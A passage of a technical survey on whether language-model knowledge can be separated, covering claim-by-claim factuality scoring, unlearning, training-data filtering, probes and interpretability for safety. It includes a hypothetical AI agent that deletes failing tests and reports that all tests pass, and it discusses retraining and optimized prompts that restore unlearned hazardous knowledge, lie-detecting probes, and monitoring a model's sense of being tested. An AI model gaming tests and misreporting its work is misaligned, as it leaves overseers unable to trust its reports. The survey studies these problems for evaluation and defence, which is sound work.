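*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind of training so far. Its method, GRAM, adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive domain. One model with 800 million parameters had separate groups for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Each group can be kept or deleted, so a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. Deleting a group removed knowledge of its domain nearly as well as never training on that text, and retraining on harmful text did not easily restore it. When half the text had no labels, GRAM removed more knowledge than leaving out the labeled text did.

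The researchers also trained seven models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. After they deleted the virology neurons, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, though they were still better at it than smaller models in absolute terms. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that nobody has tested the method at the scale of the most capable models, and that the results measure how well the models predict text rather than how well they perform real tasks. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

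All of these methods separate whole domains, so a group of neurons that holds virology can still mix thousands of facts about viruses. Reserving a region for each fact would quickly use up the network. The Wikipedia model gave biology one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, so it has room for at most 32 such regions. An owner would also have to decide before training which facts might need changing. Reserving a region for chief executives could protect a model's knowledge of chemistry from an edit about Home Depot's chief executive, but not its knowledge of who runs Lowe's.

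*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) works at a finer scale by letting the regions overlap. It gives each source of training text a pseudo-random selection of neurons from a shared pool. To make the model forget a source, its owner stops using that source's neurons or permanently deletes them. With selections of 100 neurons from a pool of 10,000, two sources would share one neuron on average ($100^2/10{,}000$), so deleting one source's neurons would usually remove little of what the model learned from any other. But forgetting a source may not remove a fact that other sources also state. If dozens of news reports say that Ted Decker runs Home Depot, a model that forgets one of them can still have learned it from the rest.

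## Scoring the truth of a text by splitting it into claims

Unlike editing and unlearning, claim decomposition depends only on what a text says, so it works the same way whether a model or a person wrote the text. It requires that facts can be stated separately. It also requires that the judgments of the separate claims add up to a fair judgment of the whole text, which is harder to achieve.

### How FActScore works

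The best-known method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems of the time to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model broke each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then looked up each claim in Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of a text $y$ is

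$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

A system's score is its average over the questions it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues scored claims instead of sentences because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences contained both kinds.

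Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. But the score can be accurate even when individual judgments are wrong. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller open model did, but most of its mistakes were approvals of unsupported claims, which inflated the score. The best variant with the smaller model made mistakes in both directions, and these largely canceled out.

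The score rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim matters equally, and the source's passages neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three. Newer checkers, such as HallDetect, described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), still verify texts one claim at a time.

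### How the size of a claim changes the score

Suppose a program splits a text into ten claims and the source supports eight of them, so the text scores 0.80. One of the supported claims is "Richard McPhail, formerly the finance chief, became chief executive on November 23". Another program might split this claim into three, about McPhail's old job, new job and starting date. If it also splits one other supported claim into three, the source supports 12 of 14 claims, and the same text scores 0.86.

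Splitting the two false claims instead could raise or lower the score. If all six resulting claims are false, the score falls to 8/14, or 0.57. If each original claim was wrong only about a date, four of the six are true and the score is again 0.86.

A text's score, the share of its claims that are true, can depend on how many claims a method splits it into. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison of splitting methods in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9. If four claims were false in either case, the score would be 0.80 with 20.2 claims and 0.88 with 32.9.

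Detailed instructions have not produced agreement on how large a claim should be. For *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) had people and seven language models split German administrative documents into facts, using guidelines that had been revised several times. Agreement varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. The annotators differed most in how finely they split sentences containing "and" or a condition. For example, "The dog was brown and very tall" could count as one fact or two. Only three documents had two human annotators, so the evidence about agreement between people is thin. In FActScore, by contrast, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels for whether a source supports a given claim. People seem to agree much more on that than on which claims a text contains.

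Giving every claim the same weight causes a related problem. A writer can add ten trivial truths to the text with eight supported claims out of ten, and its score rises to 18/20, or 0.90. A writer can also raise the score by leaving out anything doubtful. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, describe a common remedy for short answers, which sets a target of $K$ supported claims. If the source supports $S$ claims, recall is

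$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

and the final score, called F1@K, is the harmonic mean of recall and the share supported. With a target of 20, the original ten claims have a recall of 0.40 and a final score of 0.53. After the two true claims become six, recall is 0.60 and the final score is 0.71. The remedy penalizes short answers but makes the score even more sensitive to the size of a claim.

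Some automatic scores are even easier to inflate. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that adding phrases that assert a text is factual, without otherwise changing its content, could raise most specialized scores. Language models prompted to judge factuality were less affected.

### Claims that lose their context

A short claim may not identify what it is about. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson includes the claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once a program has separated this claim from the rest of the text, a checker can find evidence about another Ann Jansson and approve the claim. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows that a whole paragraph combining the lives of two people called Dick Hanley can score 100% on FActScore, because Wikipedia supports every sentence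 for one Hanley or the other.

Adding context to a claim can make its subject clear, but too much context causes a different error. If the claim calls Jansson "the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF", an article that confirms the medal but omits the birth date doesn't support the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a claim to identify its subject while adding as little as possible. Their method first uses a model's own knowledge to check whether several people or places share the name. If so, it adds one distinguishing detail, such as a profession.

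Gunjal and Durrett tested how often excess context makes a supported claim look unsupported, using 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. They had a model add context to each claim, then looked for claims that now contained a second fact. For these, they generated an article that supported the original claim but left out the second fact. With a simple instruction to add context, 13.4% of all the claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% under a more restrictive instruction. They judged that 72.5% and 43.8% of these claims, respectively, really contained too much context, which is about 6% of all claims on average across the two instructions. If errors were independent, an answer with 15 claims would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one such claim. However, the articles were generated to expose the problem, so these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable,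 not how often ordinary sources would cause an error.

Some claims can also be true only if other claims are. Suppose a biography falsely reports that a novelist won a prize, then adds that the prize was worth $10,000 and that the novelist gave the money away. Because there was no prize, neither of the last two claims can be true. Min and colleagues' annotators labeled such claims irrelevant, and the score counts them as failures. About 10% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies received this label, mostly because they depended on an earlier unsupported claim. If the novelist's biography contained ten claims and the other seven were supported, this one mistake would reduce its score to 0.70.

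### True claims that mislead together

A text can score 100% and still deceive its reader. Here is an invented example:

> Ruiz became manager of the plant in 2024. The boiler exploded that year. Ruiz resigned in 2025.

Suppose the boiler exploded in January 2024, the company hired Ruiz in March to rebuild the plant, and Ruiz resigned when the work was finished. All three sentences in the passage are then true, but their order suggests that the explosion happened under Ruiz, and putting the resignation last suggests that the explosion caused it. The passage also omits the reason the company hired Ruiz, which would have corrected both impressions. A more thorough program could add the implied claim that the explosion came after Ruiz's appointment and mark it false. But that claim appears nowhere in the text, so the program would have to predict what a reader is likely to infer.

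Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from stories that present true events in a misleading order. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model split each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a fluent story in the new order. In one example, the original story is that Mike was violent, Amy left, and she later went out with John. The altered version suggests that her outing with John provoked the violence.

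With GPT-4o-mini checking the claims, FActScore scored an accurate summary above an altered one 50.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the same model judged each summary as a whole, the figure was 64.2%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so this result is little guide to how well current models would judge whole summaries. A stronger model would not fix FActScore, though, because checking each claim alone discards the order of events.

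Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, still splits the text but also compares the order of events with the source:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1 - \alpha)\, S_D$$

Here $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, $\alpha$ is the proportion of claims that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is the share of event pairs in the right order. In the passage about Ruiz, two of the three pairs are in the right order, so its score falls from 1 to 0.67. On the full test, DoveScore reached 65.3%, only about one point better than judging the whole summary. When the shuffling was subtle, it did slightly worse than the best whole-text judge.

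A text can leave out something important even if all its claims are true, so finding omissions requires a different kind of check. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) looks for such gaps by splitting both the sources and the answer into statements. It links statements that imply one another and lists the source statements that nothing in the answer implies. It can also find the smallest set of statements that would complete the answer. The method depends on having sources that contain what the reader needs and on estimating which of their statements are relevant.

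### Keeping the qualifiers

If the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" is scored as one claim, it gets no credit even when only the year is wrong. Reducing it to the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) loses the date and the exclusion, which a checker needs to find the right figure. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the triple and attaches the date and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. The checker receives all three parts together but marks each one separately, so the sentence scores 2/3 if only the year is wrong.

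In a test on 157 of the FActScore biographies with five different models, TriQua's scores differed from those based on human labels by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average. VeriScore, which keeps qualifiers inside one sentence, was off by 8.7 to 9.0 points, and RefChecker, which uses plain triples, by 8.5 to 10.1. TriQua's advantage is consistent but small, and RefChecker sometimes ranked the biographies more accurately.

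Part of the gain may come from counting claims the way the annotators did. The human scores are based on FActScore's small claims, which favors methods that count small units. When Liu and colleagues gave each triple and its qualifiers a single mark, the average error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. TriQua was also better at preserving the meaning of more abstract texts. One judge model rated 98.5% of TriQua's claims as following from the original text, compared with 92.9% for RefChecker.

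Partial credit isn't always appropriate. Suppose a text written in December 2026 reports that Ted Decker is currently chief executive of Home Depot. TriQua could treat Decker's job as the triple and "currently" as a qualifier. If the checker marked only the qualifier wrong, the claim would score 0.5, even though a reader who wanted to know who runs the company would get a completely wrong answer.

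### Combining the evidence

FActScore assumes that its sources agree, but web pages often contradict each other. FactReasoner, by Marinescu and colleagues, treats each claim and each retrieved passage as possibly true or false. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for each claim and 0.99 for each passage. A language model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and FactReasoner uses these estimates to calculate how probable each claim is given all the evidence.

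In one of their examples, the first passage supports a claim with strength 0.8 and the second contradicts it with strength 0.9. If both passages were certainly reliable, the probability of the claim would be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

Allowing a 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises this to 0.32, so the claim counts as unsupported. A third passage then contradicts the second. It doesn't address the claim itself, but it makes the objection less credible, which raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

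On the labeled biographies, using Llama 3.1 70B, FactReasoner reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore. F1 combines the share of approved claims that are supported with the share of supported claims that the method approves. The gain came from pooling the evidence. When each claim could use only the passages retrieved for it, F1 was 0.71, no better than FActScore. Letting every claim use every passage raised it to 0.83, and comparing the passages with one another added nothing. Pooling makes sense for biographies, where a passage retrieved for someone's birthplace may also confirm their profession. On four other sets of questions, FactReasoner's results were comparable to those of its competitors, but there were no human labels to check which were right.

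With pooling, a biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim requires up to 2,883 comparisons, because each claim is compared with up to 93 different passages, whereas FActScore queries the model 31 times. FactReasoner also links claims only to passages, not directly to each other, so it cannot directly represent that the value of a prize depends on whether someone won it, or that the order of true events is misleading.

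### Measuring the quality of a split

Mistakes in the splitting can also distort the score. If a text gives the wrong birth date and the program that splits it substitutes the right one, the checker marks as true a claim that the text never made. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes three measures for detecting such problems. Completeness is the probability that the claims together imply the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original implies, whether or not they are true. Semantic entropy detects repetition by grouping claims that overlap in meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups' shares. It uses the same formula that measured uncertainty in the unlearning tests, but with natural logarithms. Four distinct claims score 1.39. If three of the four are paraphrases of one another, the score is 0.56. A program that returns the text unsplit gets the maximum score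 for completeness and correctness but zero for entropy.

Entropy doesn't determine how large a claim should be, because it keeps rising as the claims get smaller. Six distinct claims score higher (1.79) than four, even if the four were already small enough.

Huang used the measures as rewards to train a splitting program with 0.78 billion parameters. It scored 99.0% for correctness and 93.7% for completeness, close to or better than a model 40 times its size. Most of this performance came from ordinary training on examples, since adding the rewards clearly improved only entropy. Despite these scores, all seven fact-checkers Huang tested on a collection of existing datasets were less accurate with the program's claims than with the unsplit text. The best checker's accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported texts, fell from 74.7% to 72.4%.

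### Splitting compared with judging the text whole

The main argument for splitting a text into claims is that it shows where the text is wrong. If a biography with 35 claims scores 0.94, it probably has two errors, and the list of claims lets an editor find them. Splitting also makes long texts practical to check, because a program can turn a claim like "Ruiz resigned in 2025" into a search, while no single search will return evidence for an entire biography.

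Splitting a claim can also improve the final judgment. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) instructed models to split a claim, look for evidence for or against each part, and accept the claim only if the source supported every part, all in a single response. For four models trained to reason before answering, accuracy at detecting unsupported claims was an average of 3.76 points higher over three datasets than when they were simply asked for a verdict. Four models without this training improved on two datasets but got worse at checking summaries. Because the instructions required both splitting and finding evidence, this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting.

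In other tests, judging short claims whole worked better. Liu and colleagues compared methods on difficult claims supplied with evidence. With the largest version of Qwen3.5 they tried, direct judgment had an F1 score of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and less for the other splitting methods. With a smaller version, direct judgment scored 87.6% and TriQua 83.5%. Much of the difference arises because a split claim passes only if every part does. If a checker correctly approves each true part 97% of the time, it approves a true claim with five parts only about 86% of the time ($0.97^5$), assuming its errors are independent. Liu and colleagues found that TriQua rejected too many true claims, although some of its apparent errors came from flawed or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

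Which approach works better also depends on what the judgment is meant to measure. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had them label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. One design split the candidate into claims, another judged it whole, and a third split the reference and checked whether the candidate covered each part. The table gives the range of accuracy across three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

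| Dataset and type of wrong or partial answer | Split the candidate | Judge it whole | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA: half of the reference's answers missing | 55.0–77.8% | 69.8–85.0% | 86.8–97.5% |
| QAMPARI: half of a list missing | 92.8–97.5% | 99.3–99.8% | 99.5–99.8% |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 96.3–97.8% | 93.0–97.0% | 95.5–98.5% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims did worst when the fault was an omission, because a judge can approve every claim without considering what is missing. On a small sample, asking the judge to consider completeness did not close the gap. Splitting the reference provides a list of what the answer should contain. For misconceptions, checking the candidate's claims was at least as accurate as judging the whole answer, and clearly more accurate for two of the four judges Zhang tested on this comparison.

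These results depend on counting every incomplete answer as partially supported. Zhang relabeled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that were correct but incomplete, including one that gave the date the 13th Amendment was ratified but not the date it was passed. With the new labels, splitting the candidate beat judging it whole by one or two answers for each of three judges, and splitting the reference came last. Every judge in the study received the reference with the question, so none had to search for evidence, which is where splitting a long text helps most.

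## Which safety methods need knowledge to be separable

Safety researchers want to remove dangerous knowledge from models, keep it out of training, or show that a model doesn't have it. Some of their methods also require that the model be unable to infer the missing fact from the rest of its knowledge. None of the four senses of separability covers this condition.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

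Unlearning a dangerous fact without losing useful knowledge requires the fact to be separable under intervention. The fact also has to be independent of the question, or the model may still reveal it when someone asks in another format. Current methods often have both problems. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that even successful removal may not be enough.

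Their argument depends on the difference between knowledge and capabilities. A piece of knowledge, such as a fact, can be fairly localized, but a capability comes from combining many pieces, which may span different fields and may all be harmless. A model that has unlearned a security exploit might rebuild it from basic programming concepts, and one that has unlearned a way to make a chemical might work out another from general chemistry. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the programming or chemistry knowledge as well. The LessWrong forum post *critique of machine unlearning* similarly argues that nearly all capabilities have both good and bad uses, and that unlearning can achieve less when a model is good at combining what it knows.

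The claim that a model can rebuild deleted knowledge from what remains is an argument, not an experimental result, and its strength depends on the kind of knowledge. A model that can multiply can recompute a deleted product, but it can't work out the result of a particular laboratory measurement from general biology. If a dangerous procedure depends on details found only by trial and error, removing those details could still help. Models should be able to rebuild more as they get better at combining facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) already provides some evidence of this kind of recovery, reporting that questions that needed several facts often recovered unlearned knowledge more easily than direct questions did.

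Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognize and avoid similar flaws. Separating facts more cleanly wouldn't solve this, because attack and defense require the same facts.

They consider deleting personal data the most viable use of unlearning, because the target is specific and identifiable. Even there, the law treats deletion as all or nothing, while removal from a model is a matter of degree. For hazardous knowledge, a developer who controls access to the model can still screen requests and answers.

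### Filtering the training text

To leave hazardous text out of training, a developer must be able to recognize the passages that teach the hazardous facts. This is easiest when those facts can be stated separately from other knowledge. It doesn't matter how the model would have stored the facts, because the separation happens in the text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage that used more high-quality text. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the documents caught in the final stage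 and cleared about half of them.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored at chance when the prompt didn't list the possible answers and above chance when it did. With the answers listed, filtering suppressed the knowledge less effectively than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

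The filtered models' main advantage was that they resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in, for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the filtered models never acquired.

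Filtering training data doesn't help when the model can get the information elsewhere, such as from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking blocked most of these answers, but no combination of defenses worked when the model was both retrained and given an abstract in the prompt. If a filtered model can search the web, then, filtering only keeps it from using information it can't find there. The experiment is also weak evidence about very capable models, since even the unfiltered model got only about half of WMDP's biology questions right, where guessing would get a quarter.

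O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behavior.

Filters also remove useful text. Shilov and colleagues cite one that caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. It removed over 8% of the training data, so the model lost harmless text amounting to more than 4% of the data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead, because unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Selective gradient masking is also less affected by imperfect labels.

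Active suppression can add to the protection that filtering gives. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as many tokens of retraining as one trained with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Stronger suppression harmed other knowledge more, although this trade-off improved with model size.

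### Facts that survive the filter

A model may still learn a fact when every sentence that states it is removed from the training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed the Persian sentences that mentioned a fact's subject and object together. The model still gave many of the right answers in Persian, including some it got wrong in English, so it probably hadn't learned those from English text. To keep the facts out more reliably, the researchers removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject, which made up 8.5% of the Persian tokens.

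*Under the Influence* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Wikipedia, in which researchers removed the text that supported chosen facts. The full model had answered 13.4% of the 7,731 test questions correctly, or about 1,036, and the filtered model lost 261 of those answers, about a quarter. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, which understates the effect of filtering because the full model had answered so few questions correctly. The filtered model also got some facts right that the full model had missed, which made the net fall smaller. The paper attributes these gains to interference in the multiple-choice scoring.

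A model can also infer a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One distance narrows the location only to a circle around a known city, but several together fix it. After about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and say what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from single flips, or wrote down a function's definition after seeing only its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, but the ability was unreliable, especially when the hidden structure was complex.

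These tasks are easier in some ways than recovering a fact from filtered text. Every example about the hidden city carried the same label, and the model already knew about Paris, so it only had to connect a new name with a familiar place. Hints about a hazardous fact would be scattered through unrelated text with no common label. But the experiment used older models, and a current model can also combine the hints in writing when someone asks.

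Later work confirms that models have this ability, within limits. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then infer which chatbot had produced certain examples, but only for some behaviors. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites a study in which models trained to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky.

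*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that in five models, the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. A model that has learned to associate two properties may infer one from the other even if they are unrelated. For example, if everyone it has read about at one company lives in Oslo and plays chess, it may conclude that a new employee plays chess. A model trained on filtered text could therefore fill a gap in its knowledge correctly or incorrectly, depending on which associations the remaining text contains.

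### Testing whether knowledge is absent

After unlearning or filtering, a developer needs evidence that the knowledge is gone. One failed question isn't enough, because a model can fail under one wording and still answer correctly under another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model invented facts in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:". They then replaced one internal vector, the one just before the answer, with the corresponding vector from the wording that worked. Accuracy on the second wording rose from 0% to 96.3%, which shows that the model had the facts even when it failed to give them.

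A second model scored 97.7% on the second wording because it had first learned other facts in five formats. Both models had received identical training on the new facts. The earlier examples helped even when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the model had learned how to respond to a format and not just more about capitals.

Much larger models also encode facts that they fail to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often, with a gap that often exceeded 25%. Hazardous details are likely to be rare, so direct questions may not reveal them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models seemed to have forgotten more on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice ones, and that much of the apparent forgetting disappeared on questions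 not used in unlearning.

Testers can also retrain a model briefly to see whether the knowledge comes back. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with RMU. Training on five examples from the retain set raised this to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples can't teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the model must have kept most of the answers.

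With more retraining, however, the test itself can raise scores. Feng and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, and its accuracy also rose for other invented authors it had never read about. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped it guess.

An optimized prompt can have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry

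$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

They estimate that the correct answers recovered in one well-known attack amount to about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the prompt could in principle have contained the answers. This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't show that the attack worked that way. But a prompt they optimized on a model that had memorized the test raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

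A correct answer is good evidence that a model has the knowledge if the test couldn't have supplied the answer, but a wrong answer shows only that one attempt failed. Testers can get better evidence that the knowledge is gone by applying the same attacks to the unlearned model and to a model that never saw the material. If both need about as much retraining to reach the same score, the unlearned model probably has little left to recover.

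### Probes of a model's internal activity

A probe might find knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared the two on about 1,700 questions. For each question they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model, added the right answer if it was missing, and measured

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

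They calculated $K$ once with scores from a probe and once with scores from the model's output probabilities. Averaged over three models, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe's scores, ranging from 14% higher in Llama to 57% higher in Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

However, some knowledge that seems hidden is visible in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" every time, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but comparing the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" did so 89% of the time. Correcting for the model's bias toward "YES" raised its accuracy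 from 50% to 81% without a probe.

A constant bias toward one answer can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. But they trained their probe on about 2,000 labeled questions about the same four relations, such as spouses and record labels, so it may have partly learned what correct answers to such questions look like.

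A probe can also fail to find knowledge that is present. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained to recognize correct answers on one task generally failed on others. Models may still have a general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B failed to carry over between some kinds of honesty test, but a single probe trained on all of them did well on all of them. One of the failed probes scored 0.28, where 0.5 is chance, because it detected a real difference but labeled it backward. Reversing its answers would have given 0.72.

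How well a probe works as a safety test depends heavily on its training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes trained only on examples where a model answers truthfully. In those examples, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the probe may learn to detect either one. The two differ only when the model lies, which is when the tester most needs the probe to work.

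### Factuality scores as a check on models

Suppose an AI agent reports that it changed a program and that all the tests now pass. Both claims are true, but the tests all pass only because the agent deleted the ones that failed. A score that checks each claim separately would give the report full marks. The score would also miss false impressions created by the order in which true events are reported, and one dangerous lie in a long report would barely lower it.

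A checker could catch the deleted tests by comparing the agent's report with its action log and a list of what the report should mention. If the agent also explained why it deleted the tests, there might be nothing to check the explanation against. An honest explanation and a dishonest one would then get the same score.

### Assurance from interpretability

Some researchers hope to show that a model is safe by breaking the network into parts and working out what each part does. The parts have to account for nearly all the computation, since a dangerous step could otherwise happen in the rest. They also have to keep their meaning in situations the researchers haven't examined.

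Neither condition requires separate facts. Reading a neuron, unlike removing it, does not change the facts it contributes to. Suppose a neuron becomes active whenever a model treats a situation as a test. Even if the neuron also contributes to thousands of facts about exams and experiments, a monitor can still record whether it is active while the model decides how to behave. Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron that mixed unrelated concepts, which is encouraging for this kind of monitoring.

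The concepts in a thought don't determine its whole content. "The user is deceiving the tester" and "the tester is deceiving the user" involve the same concepts, so a researcher would have to trace how those concepts are connected to tell which thought the model represents. But a warning that deception is involved may be enough to get a person to read the conversation.

Showing that a model lacks a particular fact is much harder, because researchers would have to rule out every way its concepts could combine to produce the fact, including backup routes that are normally inactive. Resistance to tampering is a different kind of evidence, and testing for it doesn't require dividing the model into parts. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the circuits for the harmful behavior.

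| Method | Separability it needs | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one person's data | Under intervention, and independent of the question | The model reveals the data in another format or loses facts about other people |
| Unlearning a hazardous capability | Under intervention, and independent of the question; the remaining knowledge must not be enough to rebuild it | The model rebuilds the capability from harmless knowledge |
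| Filtering training text | In statement; the remaining text must not imply the fact | The model infers the missing fact, or loses useful knowledge |
| Testing for absence with questions | Independent of the question | A model that has the knowledge appears not to |
| Detecting lies with a probe | Independent of the question, with truth represented alike in every context | The probe misses lies in unfamiliar situations |
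| Scoring claims one by one | In statement; the separate judgments must add up to a fair judgment of the whole | A misleading text gets a perfect score |
| Monitoring a model's concepts | None, but the parts must be readable and nearly complete | The monitor misses a dangerous step outside the parts it can read |
| Proving from a model's parts that it lacks a fact | In storage, or else a complete map of the routes to the fact | An overlooked route still produces the fact |
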